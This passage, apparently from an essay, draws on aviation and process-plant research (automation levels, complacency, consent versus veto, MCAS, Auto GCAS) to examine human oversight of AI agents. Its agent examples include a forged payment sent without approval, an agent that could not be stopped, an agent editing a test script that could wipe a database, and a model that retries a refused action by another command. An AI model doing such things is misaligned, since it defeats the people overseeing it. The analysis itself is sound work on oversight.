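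The user's role is easier to recognise in a product than a number from one to ten. An approver at level 4 is in much the same position as the person at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5. But one role can cover different amounts of oversight. In the invoice agent example, the bookkeeper is an approver whether confirming every payment or only those above $5,000. Persistent agents are harder to place because the paper defines a user as the person or AI that issues the initial request, and Ortiz issued no request for the help she received. When one agent hands work to another, the first agent is the user, so the second could count as highly collaborative with no person involved.

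To measure autonomy, the paper proposes an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, the tester repeats the tasks with increasing user involvement, beginning with approvals, until the agent succeeds. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent may run, and the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the tools or the environment changed. This evaluation captures interactions that Cihon's group could not see by reading code, but it also makes the measured level depend on capability again. An agent that fails alone moves down a level whether it was waiting for permission or couldn't do the task, though these failures pose very different problems for its overseers.

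### Do the scales help anyone design a system?

Several airlines began with cockpit policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy, according to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which reported to the FAA. With experience, they concluded that these policies had assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", as quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. A crew can use the autopilot without the automatic throttle, or fly by hand while the flight director shows them which way to steer, and such combinations can't all be placed in a single ranking. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

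Coding agents are also hard to rank by level of automation, because settings such as Codex's approval policy and sandbox are separate. A Codex agent that never asks for approval but can only read files is not clearly more automated than one that asks before running some commands but has the sandbox off, and the read-only agent may well be safer.

Drilling engineers gave the scale a long trial. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, said that the society's section on drilling automation had been reviewing the levels over its previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room was finding them useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was in the audience, stood up to check that he had understood. Chapman replied that the concept was an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose".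 (The society's reference site, PetroWiki, nonetheless lists a revised version of the 1978 scale.)

Regulators also approve aircraft designs without using levels. Kaliardos explains that specialists examine what may be hundreds of functions, including how the manufacturer has implemented each one and what it assumes about the pilot, and that categories would hide the details they need. He makes the same complaint about the car industry's six levels of driving automation. A level 1 car controls either its steering or its speed, and a level 2 car controls both. Kaliardos counts 24 possible states of the driving functions even on a coarse division, before considering which functions the human performs, so six levels must omit most combinations.

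Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, in their work on coactive design, object to what the scales measure, which is who does what. When people and machines work together, each depends on the other, so these researchers want designers to start from what each side needs to see, predict and influence. The bookkeeper might know from a phone call that a supplier has changed banks, while the agent has read every invoice the supplier sent. For a good outcome, the agent has to show that it is about to use a new account, and the bookkeeper needs a way to tell it about the call. An approval gate would score level 5 with or without these two features.

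Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that more automation does not have to mean less human control. He replaces the single scale with a grid, in which automation and control each run from low to high. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low control because they must act before a person could. Playing the piano has low automation and high control, which people prefer. A mousetrap is low on both. He is interested in systems that are high on both, such as a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make more precise cuts. He also marks a region of excessive automation, which includes the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight control system could act on one faulty sensor and was not described in the manual. Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates, which he associates with Johnson's work, so the critics of levels do not agree on what should replace them.

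His grid applies well to a whole system. The invoice firm could give its bookkeeper a list of approved accounts, a daily spending limit and an easy way to cancel a payment before it is sent, and the agent would still do nearly all the work. The grid applies less well to a single decision. If a payment needs the bookkeeper's approval, the agent does less by itself and the bookkeeper has one more decision to make. The list and the limit give control over kinds of payment in advance, but the same trade-off returns for any payment the rules don't cover.

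The defence of levels came largely in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which opened with an article by David Kaber (summarised in EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*). Kaber himself lists criticisms of levels, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he also grants that experiments on levels have produced conflicting results. But he finds the scales useful, thinks they are the best his field can offer designers, and would not discard them without a replacement. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he calls for more detailed descriptions of how people actually respond to each level, as a basis for frameworks precise enough to design with. Christopher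 Wickens, who helped devise the four stages, is more confident in the existing model. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argues that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that refining the model will fix its predictions. Only four of the 18 studies in the best-known meta-analysis of degrees of automation used anyone other than students, and the two researchers found little evidence of the predicted effects in complex work settings. They see no reason to keep a poor predictor just because nobody has a better one. In his own contribution to the special issue, Sheridan leans towards the critics. He writes that making a science of dividing work between people and machines may be "an unachievable objective", and he expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience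 and trial and error.

The critics have the stronger argument about prediction. A developer who knows that a system is at level 5 still can't predict how carefully a bookkeeper will read the four-hundredth invoice. Kaber's argument that the levels have no replacement is stronger when they are used to describe systems, because the usual alternative in product announcements is "human in the loop", which is much vaguer than any of the scales.

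The scales describe automation best when applied to one function at a time. The update that changed Claude Code's default from Manual to auto moved the selection of edits from about level 5 to about level 7 and left the other stages roughly where they were. When someone says that a person approves an agent's actions, the four stages are also a useful checklist for asking who collected the facts and who condensed them. For the invoice agent, the answers could go into a rule such as "no payment to a new account leaves the bank until the bookkeeper has seen the original invoice and said yes". An auditor can test that rule against the records, and it would have held up the $4,800 payment.

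## What happens to people who supervise highly automated systems?

The rule about new accounts works only if the bookkeeper still reads the invoices. That seems a safe assumption in the first week, but less so after a year in which the agent has got nearly every payment right and the bookkeeper has not checked a supplier's account from scratch. By then, the few invoices that reach a person are also likely to be the strangest.

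Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in process plants, with some examples from aircraft. *AI and the ironies of automation* now applies the same argument to office work that AI agents do while a person monitors them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argues that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, even if those tasks don't add up to a sensible job. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

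Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and undershoot the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for a long time may control it like a beginner, unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

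Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant. Bainbridge thinks people acquire it by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act within seconds of an alarm can't prepare this way.

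Even a job that only involves watching and calling for help is hard to do reliably. According to the studies Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concludes that alarms have to do the basic monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm has failed.

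Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, a person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them, and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. She calls the monitor's job "an impossible task". She also warns that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, and recommends that automatic systems fail obviously.

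Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and ran no experiment of her own. Researchers have since tested parts of her argument, mostly in laboratories.

### Complacency and awareness in the laboratory

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions that the routine caught stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

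After about 20 minutes, people using the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people using the changeable one. Parasuraman and his co-authors call this complacency, meaning that people rely on automation so much that they check it too little.

When participants only had to monitor, they noticed failures very efficiently, regardless of how the routine behaved. So complacency in this experiment came from how people divided their attention between tasks, and a supervisor with other work may have good reason to look away from something that seems dependable. The result doesn't contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because that limit concerns displays where almost nothing happens, while this routine failed often enough for researchers to measure detection within a few sessions.

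Bainbridge considered something like planting failures to keep supervisors alert, but thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it.

In an experiment on situation awareness published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris had participants do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. The system then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people follow the system's decision without working it out for themselves.

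The usual way to measure situation awareness is to stop the task without warning and ask questions. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, did this with 30 students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. The students worked with ten levels of automation. In two of their four ten-minute trials, the screen froze three times at random, and the researchers asked what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next. In the other two, the students had to take over full control from the automation three times, for a minute each.

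The students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plan and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped make the plan, and they let the most boxes reach the centre when they did everything by hand. These results suggest that handing over the execution of a plan can help more than sharing the planning.

### Adding up eighteen experiments

Supervisors may face a trade-off in which more automation improves results when it works and worsens them when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. They tested it in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

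The experiments involved tasks ranging from detecting faults to controlling air traffic, and few reported effect sizes in a comparable form, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated, with manual work at zero, then ranked them again by each outcome, such as performance or workload. Two conditions tied on an outcome unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

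Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if they match completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if there is no relation. With ties it can be written as

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*P*<sub>1</sub> × *P*<sub>2</sub>)

where *C* is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order, *D* is the number they put in opposite orders, and *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of pairs that are not tied in the first and second ranking. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and only the highest improves performance. Two of the three pairs agree and the third is tied on outcome, so τ = 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

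The researchers averaged tau across experiments for each outcome and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Performance on a second task while it works | 8 | +.291 | .042 |
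| Performance on a second task after it breaks down | 3 | 0 | not tested |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The evidence that automation improves routine work, in the first row, is strong. This is expected, because few people would install automation that made routine work worse. The evidence for the costs is weaker. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris fits the prediction well, with a tau of −.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure, but in a 1999 study by Endsley and Kaber, awareness rose (+.60). The tests were one-sided, which is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but two-sided tests would have doubled the *p* values and left only the first row below .05.

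Tau does not measure the size of an effect. An experiment with two conditions scores −1 if performance is significantly worse in the more automated one, whether the operator responded two seconds later or lost the whole plant. So −.337 means only that performance after a breakdown tended to get worse with more automation.

The most quoted finding came from a further analysis of six experiments comparing automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The trade-off looked much steeper across that boundary, at +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation. The researchers advised that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They also doubted the common advice that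 a medium degree of automation is best, because they found no degree below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks.

However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and their taus were −.82 and −1. Two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis had also worked on both experiments. The explanation is plausible and agrees with what Endsley and Kiris thought, but there is too little data to treat the boundary as a law.

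### The dispute over expert operators

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that results mostly from students would hold for experts in complex work. Of the four experiments with participants who weren't students, three measured situation awareness, and none of the three found that it changed with the degree of automation.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning report an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system manually and with a computerised procedure system at three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack prediction is that it falls. The experiment found no effect of the degree of automation on workload or on how well crews performed when something failed.

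Wickens and his co-authors agreed that the field lacked studies with real operators, but raised five objections to this one. The most serious is that the automation never failed. When a valve in the relief system did not close, the procedure system was still working. The experiment therefore showed how well crews handle a plant fault with good automated support, whereas the lumberjack prediction is about crews whose support has failed or misled them.

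They also questioned the measure of situation awareness. Operators had to identify which plant readings were important at a given moment, which a well-trained operator might be able to do without knowing their values. Operators also reported more out-of-the-loop trouble with more automation, as the lumberjack model predicts. The final objections were that the study didn't measure routine performance and perhaps had too few crews to detect a difference, with eight in each ordering of the conditions.

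In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their conclusion. Their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, note that the awareness measure responded to changes in the scenario and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. They also describe two further nuclear studies relevant to the prediction. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or performance when something failed. However, its participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system.

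In the other study, the automation worked more like a persistent agent. It took the plant from a cold start to half power, and operators unfamiliar with such automation stepped in when systems failed. Experts searched the data for signs that operators had lost track of the plant and chose 17 probable episodes to analyse in detail. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the deterioration they had expected did not occur.

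The objection about the valve is convincing, so the nuclear experiment doesn't test whether the prediction about failing automation holds for experts. But the objection isn't evidence for the prediction either. The few studies of experts mostly found no effect, though they had so few participants that they could have missed a moderate one.

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson studied six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. The signallers directed simulated trains for half an hour at each of three levels of automation. At the lowest level, they set every route by hand. At the middle level, they could set up fixed paths that trains followed automatically. At the highest level, a program chose routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. Halfway through each run, the researchers closed a platform at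 a busy station.

| Level | Workload before the closure (1–9) | Workload after | Performance score for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Middle | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| Highest | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

The highest level of automation gave the best average score and the lowest workload, even after the closure. But it brought the steepest rise in workload, probably because signallers who had been sitting back had to get involved quickly. They coped partly by using reminders, markers that block a piece of track, to stop the program from sending trains the wrong way.

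This is good evidence that automation can help experts during disruptions as well as normal operations. It is weaker evidence about what happens when automation fails, because the program kept routing trains elsewhere and the simulator gave only one score for each run. Balfe and her co-authors did not measure situation awareness because no validated method existed for signalling.

### Air France 447

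On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain returned from a rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

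Much of this matches Bainbridge's description. The automation handed control to the pilots during an unusual problem, they had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, and the captain had to work out what was happening in seconds. Another problem was that the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and came back when the nose went down, so lowering the nose, which was the correct action, could seem to make things worse. One accident cannot show how much each of these factors contributed, or how often automation has prevented a crash.

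### What carries over to people who supervise agents

Bainbridge distinguishes processes that an operator can shut down simply and cheaply from those that somebody has to stabilise, such as an aircraft in the air. Many agents are easier to stop than a plane or a reactor. A coding agent at an approval gate will wait overnight while someone reads the files, and nothing gets worse in the meantime. A reviewer who has lost track of the work needs time and perhaps patience to catch up, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had only minutes to work out what was happening.

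This weakens the analogy a good deal, but only where the pause works. Yue noticed the problem with her inbox but could not stop the agent from her phone. The forged $4,800 payment had left the bank before the bookkeeper read about it. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both in a bad state, and somebody then has to finish or reverse the job under pressure.

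The complacency experiment applies best to AI agents. Participants missed failures when they had other tasks to do, and people often start an agent so that they can do something else. An agent that has worked well for weeks also looks much like the constant routine. But the participants were looking for malfunctions in a simulated aircraft, whereas an agent's mistake may be a line of code that looks sensible. Researchers need to measure directly how often users miss such mistakes.

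The results on taking over apply less well to agents. The meta-analysis measured performance after a breakdown by how people did the task by hand once the automation had stopped completely, so they knew it had stopped. An agent that keeps running and does the wrong thing, as Yue's did, is more dangerous than one that stops completely, which is mostly an inconvenience. The meta-analysis counted failures to notice wrong advice under situation awareness, where the average was −.294 and results were inconsistent across experiments.

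It is also uncertain whether choosing actions protects a supervisor's understanding. An agent normally selects its own tool calls, which puts it on the riskier side of the boundary proposed in the meta-analysis. If the explanation is right, a programmer who decides how to repair a bug and lets the agent type the code should be better at spotting a bad edit than one who only approves the agent's repair. This prediction is worth testing, but two experiments on breakdowns are weak evidence for redesigning a product.

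Loss of skill may matter more in the long run, but the experiments provide little evidence about it. The flight simulation, the box game and the signalling study each lasted a few hours at most, while skills fade over months or years. Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of plant operators applies easily to programmers who have reviewed agents' code since their first job, but so far it is only a reasonable prediction. Her "impossible task" applies less completely, because a reviewer can often find a mistake by running a test or comparing a payment with the original invoice, without matching the agent's speed or retracing its reasoning.

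Her advice about handovers is easy to apply to agents. Someone who takes over a job that an agent has been doing for two days is like a plant operator arriving for a shift, and needs time to learn what the agent has changed and what it was about to do. The agent can usually wait, so a firm can give that person the quarter of an hour that plant operators used to take.

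## What did aviation learn about approving or vetoing what automation does?

An agent that waits at an approval gate is under management by consent, in which automation acts only after a person agrees. Under management by exception, automation acts unless a person steps in. Sheridan and Verplank's scale moves from consent to exception between levels 5 and 6. Researchers have tested how well pilots and air traffic controllers perform under both.

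### Pilots want to be asked

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies*. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, in which automation acts only if the pilot approves, and most often cited control as the reason. They moved towards management by exception, in which automation acts unless the pilot vetoes it, when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical.

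A request for approval adds to a pilot's work and may come at a bad moment. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) points out that automation tends to reduce work during cruise and add to it during departure and arrival, when pilots are already busy. But a pilot who has no time to answer a request also has little time to notice an unwanted action and stop it. Low stakes are a better reason to stop requiring approval, because a missed mistake then does little harm.

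In the same survey, 78.2% of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point. Many found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. According to Olson, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding it concerned reprogramming it, and the rest concerned taking manual control. So pilots could usually switch the automation off but had trouble getting it to do something else.

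### What the pilots agreed to

The survey measured pilots' preferences. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots can make an informed decision when automation prompts them for one. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions about route and altitude. Each descent contained a different planted conflict, which a pilot could catch by refusing the automation's proposed action or stepping in.

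Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the problem is the clearance itself. It can clash with other restrictions on the flight, or it can be impossible, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable but the automation carries it out badly. It may do less than the pilot expects, do more, or do the job in an unexpected way.

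The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at catching implementation conflicts, and most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

When air traffic control moves a landing to a parallel runway, the pilot enters the new runway in the flight management computer, which stores the planned route and guides the aircraft along it. Some of these computers then delete all the altitude limits stored for the old descent path, even though the pilot agreed only to change runways and nobody mentioned the deletion. Their designers assumed that the pilot would want a new path, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. But the controller still expects the aircraft to meet the old limits.

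A pilot can catch a goal conflict by comparing the clearance with something already known, such as the current altitude. To catch an implementation conflict, the pilot must predict what the software will do with a reasonable instruction. Olson explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments and instead check only the readings they expect to change. They can notice when the software does too little because an expected change is missing, but they may miss an extra action because it changes something they had no reason to check.

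Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the flight computer page containing evidence of one error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Olson and Sarter also varied whether the cockpit displayed clearances as text or graphics. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) lists the type of conflict, time pressure and trust as factors that made detection worse, but does not list display format. The layout of an individual page may therefore matter more than whether information appears as text or graphics.

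Pilots who highly trusted air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, which makes sense. Pilots with low trust in the automation also detected fewer, which is odd because they might have been expected to check it more. Perhaps the pilots who understood the automation least both distrusted it and had the most trouble predicting it.

Some of the pilots had a system that loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically, so they no longer had to read the numbers to type them in. They knew less about the aircraft's current state than pilots who entered clearances by hand, and were less likely to notice an impossible order to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some of them reacted late or started troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed faulty.

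Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft were less likely to detect the automation's inappropriate behaviour than pilots with either fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten part of their training and had not yet flown enough to make up for it.

The experiment is better evidence for a general warning about consent than for exact comparisons. It used only eight scenarios, each with a different conflict, so peculiarities of a few could explain some of the gap between goal and implementation conflicts. The groups with different amounts of experience must also have been small. Still, the system required approval from these qualified pilots, and they often approved things they would not have wanted.

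Time pressure had the same effect on an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had accepted an unexpected straight-in approach and had to hurry. They entered "R" for a beacon called Rozo, but in the flight computer "R" was the code for a different beacon, about 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The computer turned the Boeing 757 towards that beacon while it was descending among mountains. The crew took almost a minute to realise that they were flying the wrong way, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

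### Too early or too late to step in

Management by exception is meant to spare people most of these decisions. In 1911 the management theorist Frederick Taylor advised that an assistant should read all reports before they reached the manager and mark the exceptions, good and bad. Engineers later gave the assistant's job to software. In the 1990s, planners proposed letting pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Air traffic controllers would manage by exception, stepping in only when something went wrong.

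Nobody had built this system yet, so Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), invented incidents that could happen in it. They trained four working controllers, a pilot and a dispatcher with mock pages from future rulebooks. The group then went through each incident on still pictures of a radar screen, with no time limit.

In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio as two streams of traffic were about to cross. It had just reported that it was starting to climb. Its altitude reporting then failed too, so the controllers could not tell how high it was. They also disagreed about whether it would head for the nearest airport or continue to its home base, where its airline had maintenance facilities.

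One controller proposed taking direct control of all the incoming aircraft. Another said this would be "a mad scramble", and a third objected that the spacing might be twice what was needed. The group considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a busy controller would get too many messages to handle. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would leave controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace, which could make things worse. A general warning would help little because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Finally, one of them asked whether they had to do anything, since "we don't have all the parameters".

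Dekker and Woods describe three connected decisions: when to step in, how many aircraft to control, and how much authority to take from each. These decisions put the controller in what they call a double bind. A controller who acts early does not yet know which aircraft are in danger, so has to intervene broadly, disrupting a lot of traffic with little evidence to justify it. A controller who waits will have better evidence but less time, and may have to take detailed control of a few aircraft in a situation that is already deteriorating.

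They doubt that experience would solve it. After a late intervention and a narrow escape, controllers tend to step in earlier. But when controllers step in early, they can't tell whether they needed to, so they may gradually go back to waiting, until the next scare.

A fixed-threshold alarm doesn't solve the problem either. If the threshold is low, the alarm goes off before anyone can tell whether it matters, and if it is high, the controller has to take over in the middle of the trouble. Either way, the whole job passes from the machine to the person at once. Dekker and Woods would prefer a machine that continuously shows how hard it is working to hold things steady, so that a supervisor can look into a problem before having to take over.

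When an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 near San Francisco, the autopilot gave no such clear report. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot used more and more force to keep the wings level, which the instruments made hard to see. The crew then switched it off and were unprepared for the force they had to apply themselves. The aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they regained control.

The study had only four controllers looking at still pictures, so it cannot establish how often controllers on duty would intervene too late. It also did not test whether years of practice would help. But the group had unlimited time, several kinds of expertise and an obvious sign of trouble, and still could not agree on an intervention. It would probably have done no better under time pressure.

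### Two systems that act without asking

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The US Air Force fitted the F-16 with six warning systems to prevent this, but Air Force Magazine reports that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Unconscious pilots could not respond to the warnings, while conscious pilots often got them too early and learned to ignore them or switched them off.

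The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map, and continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the system pulled up immediately. When that path is about to touch the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

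Its designers had test pilots dive at the ground from many angles, and found that pilots dislike getting closer than about 1.5 seconds to impact. They set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. A pilot who is in control will nearly always have pulled up by then, so the system rarely interferes with deliberate flying. It shows converging arrows and sounds a warning before it acts, and the pilot can disable it, but it does not wait for the pilot to respond.

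Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission. Doing no harm includes never exceeding the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. This order makes sense because six earlier warning systems had annoyed pilots. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on the system not activating needlessly, on its manoeuvres resembling what a pilot would do, and on training that let them verify its reliability.

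In testing, the automatic recovery system performed 1,670 recoveries without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet before the system recovered the aircraft. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, so it has an interest in the count, but the recorded flights are strong evidence that a system requiring the student's permission could not have saved him.

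Boeing's 737 MAX had a system, MCAS, that also moved the controls without the pilots' approval. Boeing designed it to make the MAX handle like the previous generation of 737s by adjusting the stabilizer, the tail surface that helps hold the nose up or down. The system relied on one sensor. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor was faulty, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The crew did not know that MCAS existed. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, traces the crew's difficulty partly to a switch under the cockpit floor. If the autopilot wrongly pushes the nose down, pulling back on the control column trips this switch and stops the stabilizer motor. MCAS disabled the switch while it was active, so the same pull did not stop the motor. Since the pilots could not tell which system was moving the stabilizer, they could not predict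 whether pulling back would help.

MCAS worked only with the wing flaps retracted. At one point the captain had the flaps partly extended, and leaving them there would have kept MCAS off for the rest of the flight. Nobody on board knew this, and the crew retracted them again. Each time MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain countered it with a thumb switch on his control column, apparently without telling the first officer. After 21 activations he handed control to the first officer, who did not correct the pushes sufficiently, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

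Telling pilots about MCAS was necessary but may not have been enough. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, supposedly knew about it and the procedure for disabling it. Barshi and colleagues stress that the confusion on the Lion Air flight began before MCAS did anything. The captain's control column shook from takeoff onwards, warning of an imminent stall, and several instruments gave conflicting readings. A pilot in that position has to work out which instruments to trust before an override is useful.

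Auto GCAS is in effect permitted in advance to make one brief manoeuvre in one situation, and the pilots who fly with it know what it may do and when. MCAS acted on much less certain evidence, could act repeatedly, and disabled the pilots' usual way of stopping it.

### Applying the lessons to permission prompts

Approval and veto both need time, but in different ways. A veto works only if

*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>judge</sub> + *t*<sub>stop</sub> < *t*<sub>harm</sub>

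where the terms on the left are the times a person takes to notice the action, judge it and stop it, and *t*<sub>harm</sub> is the time from the start of the action until the damage is permanent. An unconscious fighter pilot cannot meet this condition. The controllers could shorten their judgement only by acting on less evidence. With consent, the action does not start until the person answers, so it is enough that waiting is cheap.

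Permission prompts work well here because waiting usually does little harm when the agent is writing code. But the agent gets nothing done in the meantime, so users may put themselves under the same time pressure that made pilots miss conflicts. A veto is much harder to use in time, because a command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone has read it. Yue noticed the problem with her inbox quickly, but stopping the agent took too long.

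People also need some information from outside the system they are checking. Pilots could compare a clearance with their own knowledge of the flight. According to Olson, a second pilot who confirms an entry catches relatively few extra errors, because both pilots share much the same picture of the situation. An agent's permission prompt typically contains a command and perhaps the model's explanation of it. Someone who approves because of the explanation is checking the model against its own account. A programmer who knows the project or a bookkeeper with the original invoice open can do better, but a second colleague who reads only the same prompt probably adds little.

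The proposal also has to be readable, so that a person can tell from it what will happen. Prompts for file edits are usually clear because they show the old and new lines. Prompts for shell commands can be much less clear. In the run on auth.ts, the user might see a request to run `npm test`. That command runs whatever script the project lists under the name "test", and the script could clear a database before it tests anything. The agent may even have edited the script a few steps earlier. Like the pilot who changed the runway, a user who approved the command as a harmless test would be agreeing to a short instruction that does more than it seems to. A clearer prompt would show the script and what it can access. Researchers have begun to measure how often users catch dangerous actions in ordinary prompts.

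Finally, the person needs the power to refuse, stop or undo the action. A prompt makes it easy to refuse one call, but the model may then try another command with the same effect. The Lion Air captain had a similar problem when he countered each push of MCAS without removing its cause. Users who want the agent to give up an aim have to say so, or remove its access to whatever they want to protect. Undoing a completed action can be harder still. If the test script has cleared a remote database, the user needs a backup to restore it.

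## How do process plants decide what to leave to the operator?

A database backup helps whether or not anyone spotted the bad test script in time. Engineers at chemical and nuclear plants prefer safeguards like this. They rely on an operator only where they can show the operator will have enough time and information to act.

In a vessel where chemicals react and give off heat, for example, a control system adjusts the cooling water all day to keep the temperature steady. If the control system fails and the temperature climbs, an alarm sounds and an operator is supposed to open a second water supply. If the operator doesn't, a separate automatic system shuts off the feed. The last safeguard is a relief valve, which the pressure forces open before the vessel bursts. The operator has one chance to act, and two safeguards remain if the operator misses it.

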